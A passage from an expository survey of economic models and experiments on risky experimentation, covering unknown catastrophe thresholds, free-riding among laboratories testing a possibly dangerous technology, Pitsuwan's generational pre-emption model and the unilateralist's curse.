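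Here π is the legacy, k is the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe strikes, and r is the rate at which the user discounts the future. The fraction k/(k + r) accounts for the delay before the catastrophe strikes. If the limit still lies ahead, a small advance has a chance h per unit of scale of crossing it, and crossing it causes damage D. If the user has already crossed the limit, the advance only makes the coming catastrophe worse, by D′ per unit of scale.

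When D′ is small compared with hD, a larger legacy lowers the right-hand side, and the user goes further. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and restraint would hardly soften it, the user has little reason to give up the benefits before it arrives. In their simulation of a pandemic, a planner who puts economic activity first lets infections rise to 50 if no collapse of the health system is pending, and to 110 if one is certain. In their model of a carbon budget, a large enough legacy makes it optimal to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

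When retreat would greatly reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the user more careful at first. In another simulation, where the planner gives more weight to preventing deaths, infections start at 230 and the planner imposes a complete lockdown. If no collapse follows, the legacy shrinks, the planner gradually relaxes the lockdown, and infections return to 230. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but does not change the final level of infections. Users who have not yet advanced very far may retreat in this way and later go beyond any level they have tried before.

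Diekert had argued that users still test at most once when the consequences are delayed. The two results are compatible because, in his basic model, users cannot reduce the damage once they have crossed the limit.

Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had a more lenient Covid-19 policy than Finland and Norway. On their reading, Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus was essentially impossible to contain, while the other two countries still hoped to prevent a catastrophe. This explanation works only if retreat would have done little to limit the damage. Otherwise, in their model, the country that thinks a catastrophe is already on its way should lock down hardest.

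Liski and Salanié also report a two-country example from an earlier version of their paper. In this example, one country's decision to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too, sometimes with the best possible result for both.

### Known and unknown limits in the laboratory

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment related to whether real people would hold back at a limit they could not locate. In Magdeburg, 500 students played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five versions. Two of the versions came from an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg.

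Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each, all representing cuts in emissions. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a limit, every player lost €15. The limit was 150 chips in one version. In the others, the computer drew it with equal probability from a range centred on 150, only after everybody had contributed. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

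Theory predicts that players can avoid the catastrophe in equilibrium only if the range is narrower than a threshold. Suppose the others have contributed enough to bring the total within the range. Another expensive chip then costs a player €0.95 after its own return. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the player should contribute it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so the player should keep the money. The threshold is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Below it, avoiding the catastrophe is an equilibrium, but so is contributing nothing. Above it, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium, even though the group as a whole would gain by paying for complete safety.

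| Limit, in chips | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | What happened in the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | Catastrophe in both |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | A chance of 30% to 80% of avoiding it |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | None | Catastrophe in all ten |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | None | Catastrophe in all ten |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | None | Catastrophe certain in nine, 93% likely in one |

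Behavior changed sharply where the theory predicted. When the range was wide, players still contributed much more than the predicted zero, probably because some of the chips were so cheap. But they fell short, and even the most generous group in the 140-to-160 version contributed only 139. When the limit was known, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18% when the range was widest.

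The players had only one chance to contribute. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) criticized this feature because countries can observe and respond to each other's actions. They ran a ten-round game with forty groups of six, who had to reach a total of either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning that put the limit between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably so. One that put it between $84 and $156 did not have this effect. Better information about a limit may therefore come too late, or be too imprecise, to help a group that has already lost the habit of cooperating.

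### Does this carry over to experimentation?

The incentives in the two-user illustration are similar to those in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. In the illustration, A stays at the safe level when the width of the range that may contain the limit, 1 − s, is no greater than A's stake, s/2. Barrett and Dannenberg's players should contribute when the width of their range is no greater than their €15 stake divided by the €0.95 cost of a chip. In both games, one player's restraint barely changes the odds of catastrophe if the range is wide. The laboratory results are good evidence that people respond to how the width of the range compares with their stake.

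The rates of catastrophe in one game may not apply to the other, because doing nothing has opposite effects in the two. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups began in danger and had to pay to reach safety, so players who were confused, distrustful or passive made a catastrophe more likely. In the other game, a user at a safe level stays safe by doing nothing. The students also could not learn from a first step before deciding whether to take another. Their game therefore fits best where use keeps growing unless somebody pays to restrain it, as with greenhouse gas emissions. It fits much less well where a laboratory must decide to start a new kind of experiment, and probably makes catastrophe look too likely in that case.

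In the shared-resource experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg review, players each claim part of a resource of unknown size and get nothing if their claims add up to more than there is. Players claim more when uncertainty about the size increases greatly, but moderate increases have no significant effect. The researchers mostly attribute the larger claims to errors of judgement, such as overestimating the resource when its size is uncertain.

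Self-interest could produce a similar pattern without any such errors. Suppose five players share a resource whose average size is 100. In equilibrium, they can claim 100 in total if they know the size and 95 if it lies between 95 and 105, but they claim 125 if it lies between 50 and 150. They leave a margin of safety when the uncertainty is small, but when it is large, each player would have to give up too much to leave one.

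These players have no known safe level, and they cannot build on a successful claim. In another experiment, Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015) had people exploit a shared resource that might undergo a sudden shift, and varied the probability of the shift between 0.1 and 1. The probability did not change how likely people were to exploit the resource beyond the critical point. But when the shift was certain or very likely, groups were more inclined to agree on a common strategy at the start, and groups that agreed were more likely to avoid the shift.

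## Waiting for others to run the test

In the games with an unknown limit, a user who went too far ruined the resource for everyone. Suppose instead that each player bears only the damage from its own accidents, but everyone still sees the results, as when Airbus learned from the fires on Boeing's 787.

Take two laboratories, A and B, in the running example, with a belief of 0.45 and δ = 0.5. At that belief, a laboratory that runs a trial loses 0.225 − 0.2 = 0.025 on balance. Suppose that from the next period on, both laboratories will use the technology until one of them has an accident. They only have to decide whether to start now or wait one period.

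| | B tests now | B waits one period |
|---|---|---|
| A tests now | 0.066 each | A gets 0.046, B gets 0.071 |
| A waits one period | A gets 0.071, B gets 0.046 | 0.033 each |

If B tests now, A does better by waiting, because it learns B's result without having to test, but if B waits, A does better by testing. A planner would have both test at once, for a total of 0.131, but each laboratory prefers to let the other go first. This free-riding leads to under-use.

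### Free-riding and encouragement

In Bolton and Harris's 1999 game, the risky option's payoff fluctuates continuously around an unknown average, so good and bad news both arrive gradually. As Keller and Rady explain in *Breakdowns*, Bolton and Harris found two opposing effects. The first is the free-rider effect, in which other players' trials today replace a player's own. The second is what Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect, in which the prospect of others' future trials makes a player more willing to test today. A good result now will bring the others back to the technology, and the player will then learn from their trials. The free-rider effect is stronger in equilibrium, so players test too little.

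The size of the shortfall is easier to see in a model with conclusive good news. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, replaced the fluctuating payoff with occasional successes that only a good technology can produce. In one of their examples, health authorities in several countries can give a new drug to some of their patients. The first cure proves that the drug works, and every authority then adopts it. Until a cure occurs, the authorities become steadily more pessimistic.

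Suppose a working drug is worth twice as much as the established one, and a full-scale trial of a working drug produces successes at a rate equal to the discount rate. Keller and colleagues' formula then implies that N authorities acting together should give up when the chance that the drug works falls to 1/(N + 2). One authority should stop at 1/3, two at 1/4 and ten at 1/12. A larger group should persist longer because every member benefits from any member's success.

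In the symmetric equilibrium, where all the authorities follow the same strategy, none of them tests once the chance has fallen to 1/3, however many there are. If they start from an even chance and the drug keeps failing, ten authorities together do no more testing than one would do alone, which is about 29% of what the planner would want. They also test slowly, because each authority gives the new drug to fewer and fewer patients as the chance approaches 1/3 and leaves the rest of the testing to others.

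Near the planner's cut-off, one more trial is worth running only if the whole group's gains count, and each authority receives 1/N of those gains. The encouragement effect does not give an authority further reason to run it. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), Keller and Rady give two conditions for the effect: a pioneer's trial must make others more likely to test later, and those later tests must be useful to the pioneer. In the drug example, only a cure would lead the others to resume testing, but a pioneer who has achieved one already knows that the drug works and does not need their tests.

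The authorities could take turns instead. Keller and colleagues show that this speeds up learning and raises average payoffs. But if the authorities swap roles only a finite number of times, they still give up at 1/3, because whichever one runs the last trial has no reason to go further than it would alone. If they swapped roles infinitely often, in ever smaller steps, they could do nearly as much testing as the planner wants, though still too slowly. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* treats the equilibria with infinite swapping as a quirk of continuous time, with no equivalent when the authorities move at separate dates.

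### When the news is an accident

Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* models news as accidents rather than successes and describes payoffs as costs. If an accident costs 1 and the older technology costs 0.2 more per period to run than the new one, their model is the continuous-time version of the running example.

Players can divide their time or equipment between the technology and the safe option. Let K be the total amount of use, so that K = 2 when two laboratories use the technology all the time. While there is no accident, the belief falls at the rate

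Kλp(1 − p).

Two laboratories therefore learn twice as fast as one, and an accident at either stops both for good.

With r = (1 − δ)/δ as the discount rate, a planner for N players uses the technology up to a belief of

(s/λ) × (r + Nλ)/(r + Ns).

For one player, this is the same cut-off as before. It rises with the number of players, because a single accident warns all of them. Self-interested players use the technology fully only up to

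(s/λ) × (r + Nλ)/(r + s + (N − 1)λ).

Above that belief, a player whose rivals are all testing would rather watch. In the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, players use the technology part of the time between that belief and a second, higher cut-off, and do not use it at all above the second. The table shows the results of Keller and Rady's formulas for the running example with δ = 0.5.

| Number of players | Full use in equilibrium up to | Some use in equilibrium up to | Planner's cut-off |
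|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

When laboratories use the technology only part of the time, each tests just enough to leave the others indifferent between testing and watching. With two laboratories, each uses the technology 47% of the time when they believe the probability that it is dangerous is 0.50, but 13% of the time when they believe it is 0.53. If there is no accident, this probability takes 2.7 times as long to fall from 0.53 to 0.47 as it would if both used the technology all the time.

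Ten laboratories that believe the technology is harmful with probability 0.70 never start testing, although a planner would have all of them test at once. This under-use is permanent, and if the technology is harmless, they never find out. The highest probability of harm at which laboratories still use the technology in equilibrium rises slowly as more of them join, towards about 0.61 in this example, while the planner's cut-off approaches 1.

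Even so, that limit is always higher than the cut-off of a player acting alone. A single laboratory with a belief of 0.52 would leave the technology alone, but it does some testing if a second laboratory is watching. This is the encouragement effect, which was missing from the drug example. A quiet period is good news but inconclusive, so it can lead the second laboratory to start testing while the first can still learn from the results.

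The two kinds of news also produce opposite patterns over time. In the drug example, testing starts strongly and fades as failures accumulate. With accidents, the laboratories start hesitantly and use the technology more after each period without an accident, until they are using it fully or one of them has an accident. The main danger of free-riding is therefore that they start too slowly or don't start at all.

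When the laboratories' beliefs about the technology lead them to use it part of the time, they would refuse weak evidence about it, even if it were free. The evidence would help each laboratory make its own decision, but it would also change how much the other tests, and that change would do more harm than the better information would do good. They would still benefit from a large enough amount of evidence.

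Free-riding does not always help the free-rider either. Suppose two laboratories take turns, with A testing first and B taking over once the belief that the technology is dangerous has fallen far enough. In the most unequal equilibrium of this kind, B is no better off before it takes over than if the technology did not exist, because A's accident-free trials only bring B to the point where it has to run the next ones itself, which it is only just willing to do. A does better, despite testing when the technology looks most dangerous, because it later benefits from B's tests. Taking turns can get testing started at a higher belief than the symmetric equilibrium does (0.56 instead of 0.55 in the example), but it does worse than that equilibrium at beliefs just above the range of full use.

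### Why bad news from others can be worth nothing

*Breakdowns* seems to conflict with a result in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) that the marginal value of observing another player is, in a certain sense, zero when that player's events bring bad news.

Their model again concerns research that may succeed. Two pharmaceutical firms work on related molecules, and a firm that drops out cannot return. Suppose each firm can see whether the other is still working but not whether it has had a success. If the molecules are likely to succeed or fail together, a firm that sees its rival drop out learns that the rival had found nothing, and so has less reason to expect its own molecule to succeed.

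A firm that is about to drop out would gain by staying a moment longer only if something might happen in that moment to change its mind. Its own research might succeed, but the only event it could observe at the rival is a withdrawal, which would give it another reason to leave. Watching the rival therefore has no value at the point of decision, and the firm drops out at the same belief as it would if it were alone. Before that point, the rival is still a useful source of information. As long as the rival carries on, the firm loses hope more slowly, so it may reach that belief later.

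The same reasoning applies to accidents, except that the decision is whether to start. News of an accident elsewhere has no value to a laboratory that is staying out, because it would have stayed out anyway, but an accident-free trial elsewhere can persuade it to start. In *Breakdowns*, the encouragement effect comes entirely from accident-free periods, so it is consistent with Rosenberg and colleagues' result.

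### Trials that others cannot see

Players may hear about accidents without knowing who has been testing. Similarly, a firm evades taxes in private, but everybody may hear when the authorities catch it. Bonatti and Hörner (2016) study this version of the accident game in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*. Each player still bears only its own losses.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each player picks a starting date at random, stays with the safe option until then, and uses the technology fully afterwards. With two players, this is the only equilibrium. If player A knew when player B would start, A would either test at once, to avoid wasting time while nobody was learning, or wait long enough to benefit from B's trials. Part-time use is unstable because a player who tests a little more than planned and has no accident becomes more optimistic and wants to test even more.

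As a result, players who have seen the same public events come to hold different beliefs. Suppose both laboratories begin with a belief of 0.40 and three periods pass without an accident. A has tested in all three, so its belief falls to at most 0.08. B has not tested and thinks there is an even chance that A has been testing all along. B's belief falls only to 0.27, since the lack of accidents may just mean that nobody has tested.

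Bonatti and Hörner find that players are better off when they can see each other's trials. A laboratory that tests openly without an accident makes the others more optimistic, and they join in sooner. In models with good news, players are better off when trials are hidden, because seeing others' trials fail discourages them. This is an argument for publishing how much each user tests a dangerous technology, as well as what goes wrong. Bonatti and Hörner mention an American system for identifying medical devices, which gives information on both outcomes and how heavily doctors use each device.

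Research on the opposite case, where players see each other's trials but not the results, has so far dealt mainly with good news. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille show that two players then always test at least as much as they would with public results. If neither randomizes, the number of failed trials is between one and two times what the planner would choose. They run the extra trials to look successful. Keeping results private can therefore correct under-use, but it may cause over-use instead.

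### Results that arrive late

Late results give players another reason to wait. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a research race in which investors act one after another, each investment produces its result after a fixed lag, and only the first success earns a reward. An investor must therefore consider both whether the innovation is possible and whether an earlier investor has already succeeded but doesn't know it yet.

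Suppose successes arrive at a rate of 0.5 per period if the innovation is possible, and results take two periods to appear. If the innovation is possible and everybody has invested fully during the last two periods, there is a 0.37 chance that no success is already on its way. For an investor who gives the innovation a 0.60 chance of being possible, the chance that it is possible and nobody has yet achieved it is therefore 0.22. After two periods without investment, no earlier success can be on its way, so for an investor who gives the innovation only a 0.50 chance of being possible, that chance is the full 0.50. When the lag is long enough, investment therefore falls, stops and starts again, and some who invest after the pause are more pessimistic than those who declined to invest during it.

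Fear of pre-emption drives these pauses. Klein and colleagues contrast their model with one by Gordon, Marlats and Ménager (2021), in which partners on a joint project learn of each other's successes late. Those partners also stop and start work, but they do so because of free-riding, pausing to see whether somebody has already finished. Neither model includes accidents, but the free-riding model is the closer guide to a technology whose failures come to light slowly, because a laboratory that waits can learn from trials already under way without running its own.

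### Is free-riding built into the problem?

Most of the equilibria discussed so far are Markov perfect. Hörner, Klein and Rady show in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that without this restriction, some equilibria match the planner's choice in games like Bolton and Harris's, where payoffs fluctuate continuously.

The players agree to test down to the planner's cut-off, and if any of them skips a trial, everybody stops testing for good. A player who considers free-riding then faces the same choice as the planner, because stopping would make the whole group stop. The threat must stay credible even if the other players' last trials bring good news. It does when payoffs fluctuate continuously, because good news then arrives in small amounts, and just above the cut-off each player still prefers the safe option if nobody else is testing. The argument also requires that players can respond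 to each other almost immediately.

The threat fails when a single success settles the matter, because everybody would adopt a drug that had just produced a cure, whoever had been shirking. In the best equilibrium, all players then test at full speed and stop at the cut-off of a single player. They learn faster than in the symmetric Markov equilibrium but do not persist any longer. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* gives even stronger evidence that the Markov restriction is not why they stop there. In its benchmark with public results, where two players take turns, every Nash equilibrium has the same number of failed trials as a single player would run, whatever threats the players make.

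So free-riding alone does not explain under-use. Players with the same incentive to wait can reach the planner's outcome if they see each other's trials, react quickly and learn in small steps, but not if the decisive news arrives all at once. Accidents also arrive all at once, but Hörner, Klein and Rady exclude sudden bad news from their analysis. Their result therefore leaves open whether threats could get laboratories to test a dangerous technology as early as the planner would like.

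### Free-riding in the laboratory

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested whether people behave like the players in these models. Their subjects played the game of Keller, Rady and Cripps in groups of two or three. They knew the initial odds that the risky option was good, saw one another's choices and payoffs, and could switch between the options every second until the game ended at an unpredictable moment.

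In the "strategic" version, the risky option was good for everyone in the group or for no one, so players could learn from each other's results. In the control version, chance determined this separately for each player, so the others' results were uninformative. According to the article's supplement, the researchers generated the random outcomes for the six games in advance. This let them compare how people behaved in the two versions when luck was the same.

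The control matters because people may test too little even when they have nobody to free-ride on. Hoelzemann and Klein cite a study by Hudja and Woods (2020) in which people playing a single-player version explored less than the theory predicts. *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, an earlier test of a game with information spillover, found a general bias towards too little testing, partly due to errors in decision-making. It also found a significant strategic effect.

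Hoelzemann and Klein's subjects tested less on average when they could learn from one another, and the difference was significant at the beliefs where theory predicts free-riding. They also earned more, which suggests they used the others' results. They switched between the options more often than in the control version, followed a simple cut-off less often, and spent more time with exactly one player testing. Most of these differences were larger in groups of two than in groups of three.

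In the best equilibrium that Hörner, Klein and Rady found for this game, each player uses the same cut-off as when playing alone, so behaviour in the two versions should have differed only in how fast people learned. Instead, the subjects took turns testing and free-riding, as players do in the Markov equilibria. This makes the Markov predictions more credible for small groups who cannot make explicit agreements. But the experiment concerned good news, and nobody in it had to decide whether to be the first to risk an accident.

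### The bystander's safety

All these models of free-riding assume that a bystander is spared the tester's accident, which would not be true of a pandemic.

Suppose that, at a belief of 0.45, one of the two laboratories will run a single trial. If an accident would harm only the laboratory that runs the trial, A would rather leave it to B, because A expects a net loss of 0.025 from running it and no loss from watching. If an accident would harm both laboratories equally, A expects damage of 0.225 whoever runs the trial, but gets the benefit of 0.2 only by running it. A's expected net loss is then 0.225 from watching and still 0.025 from running the trial, so A would rather run it.

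## Using the technology too soon because everyone bears the loss

The players in Pitsuwan's game are successive generations, and they have the same incentive that makes laboratory A run the trial itself. Much of the argument would also apply to rival laboratories that take turns.

### Two periods of life and one decision

Each generation lives for two periods, so one young and one old generation are alive at any time. Only the young choose between the risky technology and the safe option, and only they receive the benefit s. An accident does damage of 1 to the young and 1 to the old. Everything else is the same as in the running example, so damage still lasts only one period.

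A generation therefore makes a single decision when young, and in old age it bears the risk of whatever the next generation decides. Its expected payoff is

(s − pλ)a − δ(1 − pλa)p′λa′.

The variable a is 1 if the generation uses the technology and 0 if it abstains, a′ is the next generation's choice, and p′ is the next generation's initial belief. The first term is the benefit minus the expected damage while the generation is young. The second is the expected damage in old age, discounted by δ. It includes the factor 1 − pλa because the next generation will use the technology only if there has been no accident.

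A generation can influence its successor only through p′, the belief it passes on. If it abstains, nobody learns anything and p′ equals p. If it uses the technology without an accident, the belief falls, for example from 0.45 to 0.29. To choose well, the generation needs to know whether its successor would use the technology at each of these two beliefs, which gives four possibilities.

Using the technology brings an expected payoff of s − pλ. If the next generation would then use it too, the user also expects later damage of δp(1 − λ)λ, where p(1 − λ) is the chance that the technology is dangerous but has not yet caused an accident. Abstaining brings 0 if the next generation also abstains, and −δpλ if the next generation uses the technology. The table compares the two choices and gives cut-offs for the running example.

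| The next generation will | Using is at least as good if | Highest belief for use | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never use the technology | s − pλ ≥ 0 | s/λ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| use it unless there is an accident | s − pλ − δp(1 − λ)λ ≥ −δpλ | s/(λ(1 − δλ)) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| use it only after an accident-free use | s − pλ − δp(1 − λ)λ ≥ 0 | s/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))) | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| use it only if this generation abstains | s − pλ ≥ −δpλ | s/(λ(1 − δ)) | 0.80 | any belief |

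The last row is closest to laboratory A's situation, where one trial was going to happen and the only question was who would run it. A player whose use replaces somebody else's will accept very bad odds to get the benefit. But a player's use cannot replace the next generation's if that generation follows a cut-off, because a use without an accident lowers the belief that the technology is dangerous and can only make the next generation more willing to use it.

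### A whole range of equilibria

Suppose every generation uses the same cut-off. The cut-off is an equilibrium if no generation would gain by departing from it, given that the next generation will follow it. Pitsuwan's main theorem says that this is true of every cut-off from

max{s/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))), (s/λ)(1 − λ)/(1 − s)} to s/(λ(1 − δλ)).

In the running example, the range is 0.32 to 0.53 at δ = 0.5 and 0.28 to 0.73 at δ = 0.9. It always contains the short-run cut-off of 0.40 and shrinks to that value as δ approaches 0. Pitsuwan compares this with the folk theorem for repeated games, in which patient players can sustain many outcomes because each cares about how others will respond later.

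The second expression in the lower limit is 0.25 in the running example, so it makes no difference there, but it matters when one accident-free use lowers the belief only slightly. Suppose λ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, which raises the short-run cut-off to 0.67, and suppose everybody uses a cut-off of 0.50. At a belief of 0.65, a generation could use the technology at a small expected gain. If there were no accident, the belief would fall only to 0.57, and the next generation would still abstain. The first generation would therefore face no risk of an accident in old age, so it would break the rule. With δ = 0.9, the lowest cut-off that avoids this problem is 0.58.

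Pitsuwan also states, incorrectly, that there are no other equilibria in which all generations follow the same Markov strategy. The proof shows that the best reply to each of the four possibilities is a cut-off, but the possibility a generation faces can change with the belief, so its overall strategy need not be a cut-off. At δ = 0.5, for example, it is also an equilibrium for every generation to use the technology at beliefs up to 0.35 and between 0.42 and 0.45, and to abstain at all others. A generation at 0.43 uses it because the next one will do so anyway, while a more optimistic generation at 0.38 abstains because the next one will abstain too unless a success makes it optimistic enough to use the technology. The theorem's claim about cut-offs within the range still holds, although one line of the printed proof gives the upper limit instead of the lower one.

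### "They will use it anyway"

In equilibria with a cut-off above 0.40, generations use the technology at beliefs where they expect a short-run loss from it. For example, at a belief of 0.45 with δ = 0.5, a generation that uses the technology expects a net loss of 0.025 while young. But if the next generation will use it anyway, abstaining brings an expected loss of 0.113 in old age. Using it brings a smaller total expected loss, 0.081 over the generation's lifetime, so the generation uses it. In Pitsuwan's description of this pre-emption motive, a generation that expects the next one to wreck the world would rather do it first and get some of the benefit.

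Pre-emption in this model also requires that the next generation would stop using the technology after an accident. If the first generation uses it without an accident, the next generation will use it too, so the first generation still faces that risk in old age. If there is an accident, the next generation will not use it, which prevents a possible second accident in the first generation's old age. At a belief of 0.45, this benefit is 0.056, which exceeds the short-run loss of 0.025. If the next generation would carry on even after an accident, the first generation would face the same risk in old age whatever it did, so it would return to the short-run cut-off.

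### "If I survive, they will be emboldened"

In equilibria with a cut-off below 0.40, a generation may abstain even though it would gain in the short run by using the technology. Suppose the belief is 0.35 and every generation abstains when the belief is above the cut-off of 0.32. Using the technology would gain the first generation 0.025 while it is young. But if it did so without an accident, the belief would fall to 0.21 and the next generation would use the technology too. The expected damage from that is 0.044, which is more than the gain. If the first generation abstains, the belief stays at 0.35 and the next generation also abstains.

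The encouragement effect gave Keller and Rady's laboratories a reason to start testing, but it gives the generations in Pitsuwan's model a reason not to, because the old can no longer use what they learn from later trials and still share the damage those trials cause.

When δ = 0.5 and the belief is between 0.32 and 0.53, the outcome depends entirely on what each generation expects the next to do. At a belief of 0.45, a first generation that expects the next to use the technology will use it too and lose 0.081 on average, while one that expects the next to abstain will also abstain and lose nothing. Neither could do better by changing only its own choice. Later generations may still benefit from the first one's trial, so whether the planner would approve of it depends on how much weight the planner gives to the future.

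Pitsuwan has no theory of which equilibrium people would choose. All are equally plausible in the model, though the short-run cut-off is arguably the most likely because it is an equilibrium at every discount factor. It is also the only equilibrium if everybody knows which generation will be the last.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Both pre-emption and caution depend on the shared loss, because generations that bear only their own losses all use the short-run cut-off.

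They also depend on who benefits. Pitsuwan defends the assumption that only the young gain by pointing to the profit-seeking companies that lead research in artificial intelligence and biotechnology. In this account, the old are past the age of careers and profits and mainly want to avoid disaster. In another interpretation, each generation lives for one period and cares about its children only as far as a catastrophe would hurt them.

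The assumption that the old share only in the damage seems a poor description of medical research, since old people benefit from new vaccines at least as much as young people do. If the old instead receive the full benefit s whenever the young use the technology, the equilibrium cut-offs at δ = 0.5 range from 0.44 to 0.47, rather than from 0.32 to 0.53. Even the lowest is now above the short-run cut-off, because a generation benefits later if its success encourages the next one to use the technology. The incentive to pre-empt is also weaker, since an accident that deters the next generation from using the technology deprives the old of that benefit. Much of the width of the range in Pitsuwan's theorem therefore comes from assuming that the old share only in the damage.

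Pitsuwan finds that pre-emption disappears if the damage lasts two periods or more, because a generation that causes an accident when young still suffers from it when old. Risk aversion has a smaller effect. It lowers the technology's effective benefit, and it also widens the range of equilibria by making later damage weigh more heavily.

Pitsuwan drops the assumption of a constant accident chance in an appendix that has only two generations and sets δ = 1. Suppose the belief is 0.45 and the accident chance falls from 0.5 for the first generation to 0.3 for the second. The second generation will then use the technology even if the first abstains. The first expects to lose 0.135 by abstaining and 0.0925 by using the technology, so it uses the technology before the second can.

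Now suppose the belief is 0.35 and the accident chance rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The second generation will abstain unless an accident-free use by the first makes it more optimistic. In this version, a generation can use the technology on a smaller scale, which reduces the benefit, risk and information proportionally. The first generation does best by using it at about half scale, where a success is evidence just too weak to persuade the second generation to use it. If the accident chance were constant and the game had a known end, neither motive would change what the first generation does.

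Pitsuwan suggests extending the model so that the chance of an accident rises whenever somebody uses the technology and falls back while nobody does, but he does not solve that version. A success would then still encourage the next generation, but it would also leave that generation with a higher chance of an accident if the technology is dangerous.

### When players judge the danger differently

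The generations in Pitsuwan's model all hold the same belief, so their over-use does not come from mistakes of judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies almost the opposite case, in which players care only about the common good, but each has to judge it for themselves and any one of them can go ahead without the others.

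Suppose a technology would do more harm than good, and five players each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one of them uses the technology. If m is each player's chance of misjudging it and there are N players, the chance that somebody acts wrongly is

1 − (1 − m)^N.

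If each player independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to use the technology, the chance that at least one does so is 65% for ten players and 88% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The problem arises even when the players' errors average out, because the most optimistic player decides for everyone.

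In their main illustration, each player's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four players will wrongly act is about 50%. The chance is lower for much more harmful actions, because misjudging them takes a larger error. The curse is therefore strongest when an action is only mildly harmful or when estimates vary widely. Estimates are likely to vary widely for rare catastrophes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on such events, so people must rely on models and can reach very different conclusions.

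One person can settle a matter that many others could have decided. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin, a landowner who wanted something to hunt, released European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have done so before him, but nobody had established a wild population of any size. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The other example also involves pre-emption. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. They think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake, but he acted because he thought somebody else would do it anyway, and he later concluded that he had overestimated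 the German threat.

The two problems can make each other worse. Suppose the combined evidence puts the probability of danger at 0.60, and five laboratories estimate it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each laboratory uses the technology when its estimate is below 0.40, there is an 11% chance that at least one uses it. If the fear that others will go first raises the cut-off to 0.53, the chance is 75%. Pitsuwan derived the 0.53 cut-off for players with a common belief, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. A laboratory that knows about the curse also has more reason to expect another to go ahead, and so more reason to pre-empt.

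### Would careful players avoid the curse?

The 41% figure assumes that all the players act on their own judgement and ignore what the others' behaviour implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational players with a shared goal would not do this. It applies a result from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 work on voting.

Imagine five scientists who could each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be useful or harmful. The possible benefit is as large as the possible harm, and each scientist judges the paper correctly 90% of the time. One of them thinks it is useful. Her decision matters only if the other four stay silent, because otherwise the paper comes out anyway. If they are all following their own judgement, their silence means that all four think it is harmful. With one favourable judgement and four unfavourable ones,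 the odds are 729 to 1 that the paper is harmful, so she should stay silent too.

But if all the scientists reason like this and stay silent whatever they think, she learns nothing from the others' silence, so she should trust her own judgement and publish. In equilibrium, each scientist who thinks the paper is useful publishes it about half the time. By the post's formula, a harmful paper then comes out 23% of the time, compared with 41% if they all acted on their own judgement. But a useful paper stays unpublished 5% of the time, which would otherwise almost never happen.

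With these rational players, a harmful paper comes out at most about 24% of the time, however many scientists there are. With naive players, publication becomes almost certain as the number of scientists grows. But rational players who cannot communicate still do much worse than a group that votes. If the same five scientists followed a majority vote, they would make the wrong decision less than 1% of the time.

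Bostrom and colleagues had already noted that rational players could manage the curse by demanding stronger evidence. In one of their examples, the true value of an action is as likely to be positive as negative. A single player should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two players, each should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. But they doubt that real people can do such calculations. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites more encouraging evidence, including a study in which companies bidding in American federal auctions allowed sensibly for the winner's curse. Those companies could learn from many earlier auctions, though, and players deciding whether to risk a catastrophe will usually have no such experience.

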